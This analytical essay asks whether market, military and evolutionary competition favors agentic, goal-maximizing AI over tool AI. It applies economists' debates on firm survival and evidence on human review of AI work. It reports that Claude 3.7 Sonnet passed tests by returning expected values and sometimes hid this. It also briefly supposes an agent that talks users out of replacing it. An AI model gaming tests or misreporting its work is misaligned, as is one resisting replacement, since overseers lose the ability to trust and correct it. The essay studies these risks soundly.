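# Does competition favor goal-maximizing AI? Market, military and evolutionary selection arguments

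## The claim that competition favors goal-maximizing AI

Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence claim that competition will replace AI that advises people with AI that acts on its own and pursues its objectives single-mindedly. Companies compete for customers, states compete for military advantage, and AI systems already in use compete for further use. The claim is a selection argument, an inference from the existence of competition to the traits that survivors will have. Economists have argued since 1950 about the similar thesis that only profit maximizers survive in markets.

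Google Maps is a tool AI, meaning an AI system that gives information or advice which a person then decides whether to act on. It compares possible routes to the airport, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, ask for another or stay at home. A self-driving car may run the same comparison, but it then drives the route itself. This makes it an agent AI, meaning an AI system that carries out actions toward an assigned objective (here, reaching the airport) without a person approving each step.

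The distinction between tools and agents entered the debate through Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a group working on the safety of future superhuman AI. Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the Institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. He described both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, whereas a tool summarizes the calculation for its user, including the action's probable intermediate effects and other actions that score well. He argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can build the tool without building the agent.

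Emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had exchanged a year earlier show how little separates a tool from an agent. Karnofsky sketched his tool in a few lines of code for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute. The program loops over all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, keeps the best so far, and finally reports it. If it executed that action instead of reporting it, it would be an agent. Tallinn pointed out that nobody would even have to change the program, since a trivial "master" program could keep querying the tool and carry out its answers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a similar problem with the non-agentic "Scientist AI" they propose, because a user can ask it how to reach a goal, act on the answer, feed back the results and ask again. So the boundary depends at least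 as much on how people deploy a system as on how they design it, and crossing it may take little effort. In 2011 Karnofsky thought that hooking a car up to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but the next year Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute observed in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that AI programmers already found self-driving cars more interesting than maps.

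Yudkowsky also doubted that displaying a plan is as harmless as it sounds. A program that must explain a very complicated plan has to choose among possible explanations, so it needs some measure of a good one. If that measure is the user's understanding or approval, the program is searching for ways to affect what the user believes. The program is therefore still optimizing, even if it can act on the world only through a person.

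### The argument as a chain

Tallinn put an early version of the competition argument to Karnofsky on 25 May 2011. Where several groups run rival systems, he wrote, each is under strong pressure to improve its system's predictions, to cut the time the system spends waiting for a human, and to sabotage the others. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it barely relevant, because the first reckless owner to switch on such a system would probably win outright without a long contest. In 2012, still without denying that rivals gain by letting AI act, he added that a programmer who unleashed an agent in a race for power would be going against conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security against such people.

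Later statements are more confident. Bengio and colleagues hold that economic and military competition is already selecting for more agentic and autonomous AI. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk, explains that the laboratories build agents because users want them and investors like them. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that agents will also be the more intelligent of the two. Written out in full, the argument has five links:

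1. An organization gains on its rivals when it lets AI act without asking a person.
2. Organizations that keep asking lose ground.
3. The AI that remains in use is therefore agentic.
4. Among agentic systems, those that do best are optimizer-like: they behave as if choosing, across many situations, whatever best serves one stable objective.
5. Optimizer-like AI may be dangerous.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each link has an 80 percent chance of holding if the links before it hold. The whole chain then has about a 33 percent chance of holding. This example shows why evidence for one link is not enough to establish the rest. The 33 percent figure is not an estimate, and AI could turn out dangerous by some other path.

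Whether an organization gains by letting AI act without human approval depends on the task. Yudkowsky noted that a computer reallocates memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without consulting anyone, because human advice on such matters isn't worth the trouble of getting. In other tasks, a human check catches serious mistakes. An organization that gains by letting AI trade shares on its own may not gain by letting it prescribe drugs.

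Even a real gain for one firm does not necessarily ruin another. A slower firm may keep customers who value caution, or it may copy the faster one. A regulator may require human approval at every firm, which removes the advantage. The argument holds only if the gain is large and lasting enough that cautious firms shrink or adopt the faster firms' approach.

Agentic AI can also spread without competition, since a monopolist also saves on wages by using it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says it is far from obvious that a sufficiently capable AI must be agentic, but likely that people will choose to build increasingly agentic systems. People choose for many reasons, which according to Bengio and colleagues include profit and national security, but also wishful thinking about risk, a desire for power and utopian ideals. The number of agents in use therefore does not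 by itself show how strongly competition favors them.

Even if competition favors agentic AI, I don't think it automatically follows that it favors optimizer-like AI. An agent that completes its assigned task adequately and then stops may please its owner more than one that tries to get as much as possible out of every situation.

Bengio and colleagues remark that in practice an agent does not need the best plan, because several plans will be good enough. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) traces the picture of AI as a rational, utility-directed agent to an idealized model of human decision makers. At EA Global (2018), he described agents as one kind of useful product among many, each providing some service. Competition among services might reward doing a bounded job reliably.

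Finally, the danger depends on what a system optimizes and what it can do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the risk to goal-directed behavior combined with other capabilities, such as deception, rather than to agency itself. Competition may also raise the danger more directly, even without maximizers, by rushing deployment. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions economic pressure on companies and governments to deploy agentic, power-seeking systems without adequate attention to safety.

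### Supervision, maximization and goals

The chain makes it easy to confuse three conclusions: that AI will act with less supervision, that it will behave as if it maximized something, and that it will have goals of its own. A goal of its own here means an objective that steers the system even where its principal, the person or organization it acts for, asked for something else. Some familiar systems have one of these properties but not the next.

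A thermostat works unsupervised, but it hardly maximizes anything. It has one response to one reading, so if somebody leaves a window open, it will run the boiler all night. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), allows that a thermostat plausibly has representations and goals, though perhaps not attitudes such as belief in the ordinary sense. Still, the owner sets the thermostat's goal and can change it by turning the dial.

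A chess program that suggests moves to a player is nearly the reverse case. It is a tool because it moves no pieces itself, but the moves it suggests lead toward checkmate whatever the opponent tries. This is as-if maximization, meaning behavior that matches what a maximizer would do, whatever internal process produces it. Bengio and colleagues contrast a program that searches explicitly through a tree of possible moves with a trained neural network that may propose a move at once, with no explicit search. As Karnofsky noted, one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, so describing a system as a maximizer is useful only when one fixed objective predicts what it will do in positions nobody has yet tried.

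Does a system that behaves this way really have a goal? The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts his example of a chess program, which is easier to predict by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by describing its workings. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, by Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of describing a system this way is at least good evidence that it is an intentional agent. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examined attempts to detect goals from behavior and from a model's internal states, and concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

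Customers and generals choose between AI systems by what the systems do, so the argument from competition does not depend on philosophers agreeing about goals. Two systems that behave the same way will do equally well, even if they work differently inside, until circumstances arise in which their behavior differs. Competition can therefore favor maximizing behavior directly, but inferring goals from that behavior requires a further premise about the inner workings that produce it.

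A company shows the same gap on a larger scale. It acts without anyone approving each step, and in a harsh market it may look like a profit maximizer even if nobody in it is trying to maximize profit. The managers might follow habits and the founder might want to be famous, while the firms whose habits lost money have closed. Profit maximization would then describe how the surviving firms behave, even though none of them aims at it. A company can also have a sincere goal in its charter and pursue it badly for decades.

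The distinction also helps interpret evidence from AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem and, according to users, sometimes hid that it had done so. Neither the users nor the engineers wanted this behavior, so it is good evidence that a model can depart from its principal's wishes. It is much weaker evidence that the model had a goal, because the page attributes the cheating to training that rewarded it, and a habit learned in training could produce the same behavior as an objective.

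### What survives

Anyone making a selection argument also has to specify the unit of selection, the thing that persists and grows or shrinks. AI is subject to three kinds of competition (among developers, armed forces and deployed agents), and each has more than one possible unit.

Among developers, the obvious unit of selection is the company, which grows or goes bankrupt. But a company can retire a line of models and thrive, and a way of working, such as shipping a coding assistant that runs commands without asking, can spread through an industry in which no company fails. Whether anything has died out can therefore depend on whether we count products or companies. Web browsers are an example, taken from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Internet Explorer died out, but its maker, Microsoft, survived and later built a browser on the same underlying technology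 as Google's Chrome.

States seldom disappear, so military competition is more likely to select among weapons programs, doctrines and methods of command than among states. An army can copy a rival's use of drones long before it loses a war to that rival. It can also copy a practice that only looks effective, because the major wars that would test it are rare.

For deployed agents, the unit of selection might be a running copy, a customized version or a whole model line. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how developers and users may discard and replace agents according to their performance after deployment, and how behaviors may spread culturally. It treats gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score on an objective, as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Developers choose that objective,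 so gradient descent favors what they measure, which may not be what later wins customers.

Competition can favor different traits in each of these units. A company that maximizes profit may earn most by selling obedient AI with no ambitions, so markets could produce maximizing companies without producing maximizing AI. An agent that talks its users out of replacing it persists as a running copy, but its maker loses the sale of the successor.

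Selection arguments remain attractive because they could be used to predict the traits of systems that nobody has built yet. Hendrycks points out that people predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity, and worked out the theory of evolution before they knew about DNA. If competition favors a trait, we can expect future AI to have it whether that AI develops from chatbots, game-playing programs or some method still unknown.

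The argument needs less detail about how AI is engineered, but more about the environment in which it is selected. Hendrycks expects selection to favor selfish AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also reasons from selection, but concludes that people select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive and sycophantic, with no desire to dominate anyone. The two arguments differ on who does the selecting and what they reward. Settling that requires facts about buyers, rivals and what happens to losers, rather than details of the AI's design. Economists needed the same kind of facts about firms, and had to work out which conditions a market must meet before a firm's survival counts as evidence of maximizing.

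## When selection produces maximizing behavior

In 1953 Milton Friedman made the best-known economic version of this argument, that firms will not last unless they act roughly as profit maximizers. He argued that it doesn't matter whether a firm makes its decisions by calculation, habit or chance. If its behavior happens to match what a well-informed maximizer would do, it prospers and can afford to expand; otherwise it loses resources and survives only as long as someone supplies more from outside. Friedman compared this process to natural selection and concluded that economists may assume maximization largely because the assumption sums up what a firm has to do to survive.

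The selection argument was welcome because, as Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, there were already substantial signs by the early 1960s that a close look at firms would not support profit maximization. Friedman considered such evidence irrelevant. He argued that an expert billiard player shoots as if he had worked out the angles from the equations of mechanics, and wouldn't be an expert if his shots were much different. Likewise, a firm that has survived in a competitive market should behave as if it maximized profits, whatever its managers say about how they set prices.

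In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) divide the market selection claim into two parts. The first is that market forces weed out firms that do not maximize profit. The second is that the market then settles into the textbook equilibrium, in which every firm maximizes profit and supply equals demand. The first part can be true even if the second is false, and the arguments about AI rely mainly on the first.

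### Alchian on profit and luck

Three years before Friedman, Armen Alchian had used natural selection to reach a more modest conclusion. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he doubted that anyone can follow the instruction "maximize your profit." A firm might have to choose between a investment with a higher average return but a real chance of ruin and a safer one with a lower average return. Because their ranges of possible outcomes overlap, which one is more profitable is settled only afterward. The firm can still prefer one range to the other, but its preference will depend on its attitude to risk as well as on profit.

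Alchian therefore looked at results rather than intentions. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses. A firm only needs to do better than its actual rivals, not make the largest profit it could. As in a footrace, somebody wins "even if all the competitors loaf". This is a much weaker standard than Friedman's. If every other workshop in a town wastes a third of its materials, one that wastes a quarter will do very well.

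To show how much selection can do without foresight, Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be once the other travelers run out of gas, even though none of the travelers knew. If somebody then moves the gasoline to another road, the traffic shifts there because the travelers stranded on it can start again, although no traveler has changed course.

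The same reasoning explains why asking managers about their motives may reveal little about how an industry will behave. Suppose wages rise, and every manager truthfully says that he did not adjust his workforce in response. Firms that already used less labor relative to their capital now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. The average firm in the industry then uses less labor than before, as textbook theory predicts.

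Luck can also produce impressive survivors. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if heirs take over from the players, about a dozen pairs are still playing after a thousand years. An observer who met only the leading player in each of those pairs might think he was gifted at tossing coins. Similarly, we can't infer anything about a company's methods from its surviving a hundred years until we know how many companies started out with it and what risks they took.

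Alchian also stressed that the market selects from the actions firms actually try, not from a set of perfect actions. If none of the travelers had chosen the road with the gas stations, none would have got through, and running out of gas would not have put anyone on the right road. How common a behavior is among survivors therefore depends on both the probability that somebody tries it and the probability that it survives once tried.

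Firms also adapt deliberately, by imitation and experiment. They copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which is how Alchian explained customs such as conventional price markups. Experiments lead a firm to the best position only if it can tell whether each trial succeeded, and only if every step on the way is an improvement. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of its own rock, but it may have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. In a changing environment, the firm cannot compare its trials, since a good result may be due to the trial or to a change in conditions.

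According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists welcome Alchian's article as the revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defense of the maximization principle. The text seems fairly clear on maximization itself, since Alchian warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms' responses to change will converge on the best possible action.

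### Winter and Koopmans on the missing process

Sidney Winter wrote his doctoral dissertation on Friedman's argument. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, tested it with simple formal models of an industry undergoing economic evolution. Summarizing the work half a century later, he said the conclusion depended on assumptions about several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes Winter's critique as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection could favor maximizers, and extends it by asking what "maximizing" means.

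Selection can spread a behavior only if firms carry it over from one year to the next. Suppose a bakery makes a large profit because its owner happened to order too much flour just before the price rose. The bakery can grow on that profit, but unless it has a habit of buying flour early, its growth will not make early buying more common. In a firm, what lasts is a decision rule, a standing way of responding to circumstances. Winter objected that Alchian had left out how firms keep up successful behavior and how other firms copy it. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, which Winter wrote with Richard Nelson in 1982, fills this gap. It describes a firm as having certain capabilities and decision rules at any given time, while also searching for new ones.

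*Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm* (Winter 2004), a 1967 talk that Winter reissued decades later, compares a firm's know-how to baking. Economists describe a technology by its list of ingredients, but having all the ingredients in one place is not the same as knowing how to bake a cake. Much of the knowledge consists of operations like "stir until thick", which are easier to teach than to spell out. In a large company, each employee responds to signals from the others with an operation from his own repertoire, so a single manager may know only roughly how the whole company works. This helps explain why a firm's rules and ways of working outlast its managers and are hard for a rival to copy.

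When a good method is easy to copy, it may outlast the firm that invented it. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets about the habit of inferring efficiency from survival, raises the possibility that imitators erode an efficient pioneer's advantage, so the pioneer does not survive.

A second issue is what owners do with the profit. Friedman wrote that a successful business acquires resources with which to expand, but the owner might spend them on personal consumption instead. Blume and Easley credit Winter, alone and with Nelson, with a version of the argument that addresses this problem, in which profit maximizers come to dominate because the earnings they keep in the business grow fastest. The conclusion then depends on owners reinvesting, which not all of them do.

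The third issue is that selection changes the market in which firms compete. As the less profitable firms shrink, the remaining ones face different prices, and Nelson and Winter pointed out that the ranking of decision rules by profit may differ from one state of the market to another. A rule that would do best in the final equilibrium may do badly on the way there, and the firms using it may fail before the market reaches that equilibrium. For example, a factory designed to be the cheapest producer once demand has tripled is no use to its owner if he goes bankrupt before demand has doubled.

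Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that if economists believe in profit maximization because firms that depart from it suffer, "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization" that it implies in certain circumstances. Economists should therefore specify which firms exist, what rules they follow, how profit turns into growth and what happens to the losers, and then work out whether maximizers take over. Maximizers might take over in one market but not in another, or only after several centuries, and assuming maximization from the start hides these differences.

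### Seven conditions

Nearly all the content of the seven conditions below comes from these economists, but none of them drew up a single list. The division into seven is new here, as is some of the wording. A selection argument needs all seven before the survival of a firm, or of anything else that competes, counts as evidence of maximizing behavior.

| Condition | What has to be true | Who made the point |
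|---|---|---|
| Variety | Somebody already uses a rule close to maximizing. | Alchian |
| Persistence | Firms keep their rules, or copy them accurately, for long enough that the results count. | Winter |
| Advantage | The maximizing rule earns more than its rivals in the conditions met on the way, and not only in the final equilibrium. | Winter, with Nelson |
| Growth | Firms that earn more use the money to expand. | Friedman; Winter, with Nelson |
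| Elimination | Firms with worse rules shrink faster than newcomers with equally bad rules replace them. | Alchian and Friedman on the shrinking; the comparison with newcomers is an addition |
| Stability | The same rule stays best until it has spread. | Alchian; Winter, with Nelson |
| Explicit process | Whoever makes the argument describes the process and derives the maximizing behavior from it. | Koopmans |

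The seventh condition, unlike the first six, concerns the person making the argument rather than the market. A market can meet the first six without anyone having described how, but outsiders then can't tell it from one in which, say, the owners spend all the profits.

If a condition fails, maximizing behavior may still be common, but we can't infer that from the fact that firms survived. Managers might maximize because a business school taught them to, or because they want to earn more. Variety is the easiest condition to overlook. If every developer in a market sells agents, we can't tell from sales figures whether customers prefer agents to tools, just as Alchian's travelers could not reveal a good road that nobody took.

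Alchian's weaker conclusion is that survivors have done better than their actual rivals. This can be true even if no firm comes close to maximizing, and whether the survivors were skillful or lucky. The prediction that AI will act with less supervision requires only this conclusion. The full list of conditions matters for the further claim that the survivors behave as if they maximized.

### How long it takes

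Most of the conditions are matters of degree, so arithmetic is a better guide than a yes or no. Suppose that two rules compete for an industry. Firms using rule A grow 10 percent a period, firms using rule B grow 8 percent, and A starts with 1 percent of the total. The ratio of A to B is then 1 to 99 at the start, and it is multiplied by 1.10/1.08 each period, an increase of just under 2 percent. A holds half the industry when the ratio reaches 1, which takes

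$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.10/1.08)} \approx 250$$

periods. If a period is a year, a firm that adopted rule A in 1776 would be drawing level about now. With growth of 30 percent against 10, the same formula gives about 27 periods.

Both calculations assume that A stays better. Suppose instead that the two rules swap growth rates every 20 periods. In the slow case, A climbs from 1 percent of the industry to about 1.4 percent and then falls back to 1 percent. In the fast case, it reaches about 22 percent before falling back to 1 percent. A never gets near 50 percent, however long the contest lasts, even though it is the better rule half of the time.

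Even infrequent changes in the environment can have this effect if they happen before selection has finished. Selection takes longer when the advantage is weak, so the environment must stay stable for much longer than it would for a strong advantage.

A changing environment can even favor a rule that is never the best. In the fast case, A and B trade places every 20 periods. If each starts with 49.5 percent of the industry, a third rule, C, starts with the remaining 1 percent. C grows at a steady 25 percent per period, always slower than whichever of A and B is ahead. But A and B each alternate between 30 and 10 percent, so they average a little under 20 percent over a full cycle. C holds more than half the industry after about 110 periods. The fastest-growing rule at any given moment is therefore not the one that will dominate in the long run.

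New firms can stop selection just as effectively. Suppose that in the slow case, where A always grows 10 percent and B always 8, new firms take over 2 percent of the industry each period, at the expense of old firms of both kinds. If 99 percent of the new firms' business follows rule B because it is the usual practice, A's share levels off below 7 percent. If new firms take over only 1 percent each period, A's share levels off at about 46 percent. With the larger growth gap, A reaches about 87 percent even when new firms take over 2 percent each period. The old firms with rule B lose share in all of these cases, but whether B disappears from the industry depends on how fast new firms reintroduce it.

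### A model in which maximizers win

Blume and Easley modeled the selection process itself, as Koopmans had asked. In their basic model, each capitalist owns one firm, and firms cannot borrow or sell shares. A firm buys inputs with the earnings it has kept, sells its output in the next period, and divides the revenue between new inputs and its owner's consumption. Prices adjust each period so that supply equals demand. Some firms use their money to maximize revenue, while others follow different rules.

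This model supports the first part of Friedman's claim. Suppose that two owners are equally patient and that one firm maximizes. If the other firm never earns a higher return and repeatedly falls short by at least some fixed proportion, its share of the industry's capital shrinks toward zero. Blume and Easley also assume that the weaker firm's returns do not improve with size. The weaker firm's owner finds investment less rewarding and puts less into the business, until almost nothing is left of it.

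The assumption about patience matters because an impatient owner who runs his firm perfectly but spends most of the revenue on himself can lose to a patient owner who runs hers less well and reinvests. The growth condition then fails, and the maximizer disappears. Competition also drives out bad rules only where another firm can supply the customers. If each of two firms is the only maker of an essential good, neither will disappear, because the price of its product would rise without limit as the supply shrank toward zero.

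The second part of the claim is weaker. In one example, two firms turn the same raw material into two goods, one firm making mostly the first good and the other mostly the second. Both firms maximize, so selection has no bad rule to remove. But if the first firm has too much capital, it produces too much of its main good, the price falls and it makes a loss. The second firm, which has meanwhile grown, then does the same with the other good. When consumers want the two goods in fairly fixed proportions, these swings never die down, so the market never reaches the textbook equilibrium. For some parameter values, the swings become chaotic.

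In a more troubling example from the paper, selection keeps the wrong firms. Blume and Easley add two firms with inferior technology. The original kinds of firm, working in the right proportions, could produce more of both goods from the same material, and in equilibrium the inferior firms would produce nothing. But when consumers want the goods in nearly fixed proportions, prices swing so widely that only the two inferior firms survive. They produce a more even mixture of the two goods, so they lose less when relative prices swing, much as steadiness favored rule C. In simulations, even a newcomer that reintroduced one of the superior technologies and started with a third of the industry's capital lost all its capital.

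But if the two efficient firms merged, they could divide their capital sensibly between the two products, and the inferior firms would disappear. Whether selection produces the efficient outcome can therefore depend on the boundaries between firms, which is the unit-of-selection problem again.

These examples depend on strong assumptions, especially that firms cannot borrow. They show that selection can fail in a market full of maximizers, but not how often it does. Adding investors does not repair the argument. If all investors forecast correctly, they never fund a badly run firm, so there are no such firms for selection to remove. If some forecast badly, they may keep such firms going indefinitely. A later section discusses these surviving firms, which do not maximize profit.

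### Selection among actual firms

*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, reviews research on how closely real markets resemble the favorable case. In 1994, Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison modeled competition between organizations, with numbers set to match a large body of earlier measurements. Their simulated industries took a very long time to stabilize, and in many cases a stronger strategy never replaced a weaker one that had become established early.

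Because selection is slow, it is risky to infer much from a single snapshot of an industry. During a long transition, many firms will have bad rules, and only some of them will be disappearing. In another 1994 study, Barnett, Greve and Park therefore estimated how quickly organizations with different strategies were moving toward their long-run performance, instead of assuming they had already reached it. Without this correction, they would have missed which strategies were more effective.

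Barnett argued in 1997 that large organizations have institutional advantages that keep them alive even when they compete poorly. Small organizations lack this protection, so those that survive are likely to be good at what they do. He therefore predicted that large survivors would put less pressure on their rivals than their size suggests, and *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports that he found this. The finding is a problem for Friedman's argument, since the firms least likely to fail included some of the weaker competitors. It is also a reason to be cautious about judging a method by the large firms that use it.

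Luck does not always average out either. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens modeled firms whose performance depends on both skill and luck, where luck tends to persist from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Over time, an outstanding record becomes more likely to reflect luck than skill, and selection can come to disfavor the most skilled firms. This goes further than Borel's example, in which the coin-tossers were all equally skilled. But the result comes from a model and depends on luck being persistent and occasionally extreme.

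Competition often improves performance. Barnett's work describes "Red Queen" competition, in which rivals spur one another to learn, which makes the competition fiercer and forces them to learn more. Organizations exposed to it perform better. When conditions change, though, the same learning can hurt them, because they have become good at something that is no longer useful. This is evidence that selection and learning can be powerful while conditions are stable, and it suggests that the stability condition matters in practice as well as in theory.

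Even strong selection acts on whole organizations, each of which follows many rules at once. In biology, a harmful trait can spread by "hitchhiking" on a useful one. Similarly, a firm with an excellent product and a foolish pricing policy may grow, and its rivals may copy both. If the AI developer with the best model had also stopped asking people to approve the model's actions, its success would not show that dropping the approvals helped. Testing that would require comparing similar systems with and without a human check.

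## Whether competition takes people out of the decision loop

The economic case for removing human approval starts from the idea that customers want results more than advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern points out that a driver would rather be taken to the airport than be told a good route. An investor wants money, and a stock tip that is good for a few microseconds expires before he can read it. People settle for advice when nobody sells the result, so Gwern expects them to choose agents over tools unless the agents are considerably worse.

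Gwern's other economic point is that a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or carry out a step before the system continues, takes up a growing share of the time a job needs. People read and think at about the same pace every year, while machines get faster.

### What waiting for a person costs

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If the improved part originally took a fraction $p$ of the time and now runs $s$ times faster, the whole process runs

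$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times faster. However large $s$ becomes, $S$ stays below $1/(1-p)$.

Suppose a job takes 9 hours of machine work and 1 hour of human review. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its part takes 0.09 hours and the whole job takes 1.09 hours, about 9 times faster than before. Review now takes up 92 percent of the time, and the job will still take at least an hour however fast the machine gets.

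| Machine speed | Job with review | Share of time spent on review | Speedup from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 hours | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 92% | 12 times |

Dropping the review saves one hour in every row. With the original machine, that hour hardly matters to a customer who is waiting ten hours. With the fastest machine, dropping the review cuts the wait from about 65 minutes to about 5, which may decide who gets the order. But if the customer only needs the work by Friday, the saved hour may make no difference.

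Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, but many firms care more about how many jobs they finish in a day. A reviewer can check one job while the machine does the next, so nobody has to wait at first. But the fastest machine finishes about 89 jobs in an eight-hour day, and a reviewer who spends an hour on each can check only 8.

The firm could hire ten more reviewers. It could also check only the riskiest tenth of the jobs, which would cut the average time per job to 0.19 hours, nearly six times faster than checking them all. Or a person could approve the plan at the start and leave the individual steps to the machine. Slow review gives firms a reason to ration human attention, but they can reduce it a lot without removing people altogether.

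### Trading, chess and flying

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, fits the argument best. Several firms try to take the same opportunity, so a small delay can cost a firm the whole profit. Gwern reasons that if a person takes up half the time a trading system needs to make a decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed, and that no firm could keep many people in its decision loops and stay profitable.

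Errors at this speed can be expensive. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American firm that Gwern mentions, sent out millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $400 million in under an hour, before its staff had worked out what was wrong. A competitor took it over the following year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight for inadequate safeguards. The failure did not bring back human approval of orders, because a firm that had a person approve each one would be too slow to compete. The practical safeguard in this market is an automatic limit on orders.

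Chess is the better test of whether a person adds anything to a strong machine. In "advanced chess", each side is a human with a computer. According to Gwern's history, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, weaker players were leaving most of the play to the program but still improved the results a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes, which sometimes included clicking on the wrong square. By then, people contributed mainly by preparing openings.

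avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, passed on Gwern's broader forecast that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years. A reader objected that chess offers a limited set of moves and hides nothing from the players, so it says little about most human work. Gwern replied that Tyler Cowen and Garry Kasparov should then not have written books telling people to generalize from it. That is a fair answer to those who used chess teams as proof that people would always be needed, but it doesn't make chess a better guide to accounting.

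In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, so the human's slowness hardly matters. The essay *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* is by a player who won a North American tournament in 1996. He remembers the years when players relied mainly on printed sources as exciting and competitive, and he fears that other professions will follow his game into irrelevance. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* is more optimistic. It says that humans and engines still research openings together, but that comparing the best human with an engine stopped making sense after 2005.

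Both accounts are compatible with Gwern's history, in which people stopped choosing moves but still decided what to investigate beforehand. Chess is also unusually easy to hand over to machines, because the rules fix the objective, everyone learns the result, and a bad move injures nobody.

Gwern also doubts that airline pilots still make flying safer overall, since human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents. This inference is weak because accident records omit the flights that pilots saved, and we'd expect pilots to make mistakes in the emergencies that the autopilot can't handle. In any case, airlines compete fiercely on price and still carry pilots because regulators require them to.

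### Whether the person improves the result

Competitors have a stronger reason to remove people from decisions if people also make the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the gap between two groups in standard deviations) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly what a rule requiring human approval would produce.

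Combining people with AI worked better than using either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person gave worse results than using the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One research team tried the same setup on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

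Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. In the run of 26 October 2026, which covers 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did better where people and AI handled separate parts of the work. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, and the researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may change. But the overall pattern matches the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different experiments.

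It doesn't follow that a firm should drop the person. In some of the experiments, the human did better than the AI, so the sensible change would have been to drop the AI. Researchers also learn which was better afterward, but a firm has to choose beforehand. And averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. A reviewer who slightly worsens a thousand ordinary decisions and prevents one catastrophe may be well worth his salary, but an experiment with a few dozen harmless tasks per person would measure only the harm he does.

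Evidence suggests that human reviewers often miss rare errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default to approve each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. When Anthropic planted a dangerous command among the requests shown to paid testers, most of them approved it, while an automated check blocked most such commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so the gap between human reviewers and the automated check could be smaller in ordinary work.

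The high approval rate could mean that most requests were harmless. But the same users rejected 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that people supervise better when judging a few large choices than hundreds of small ones. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How much supervision people have given up

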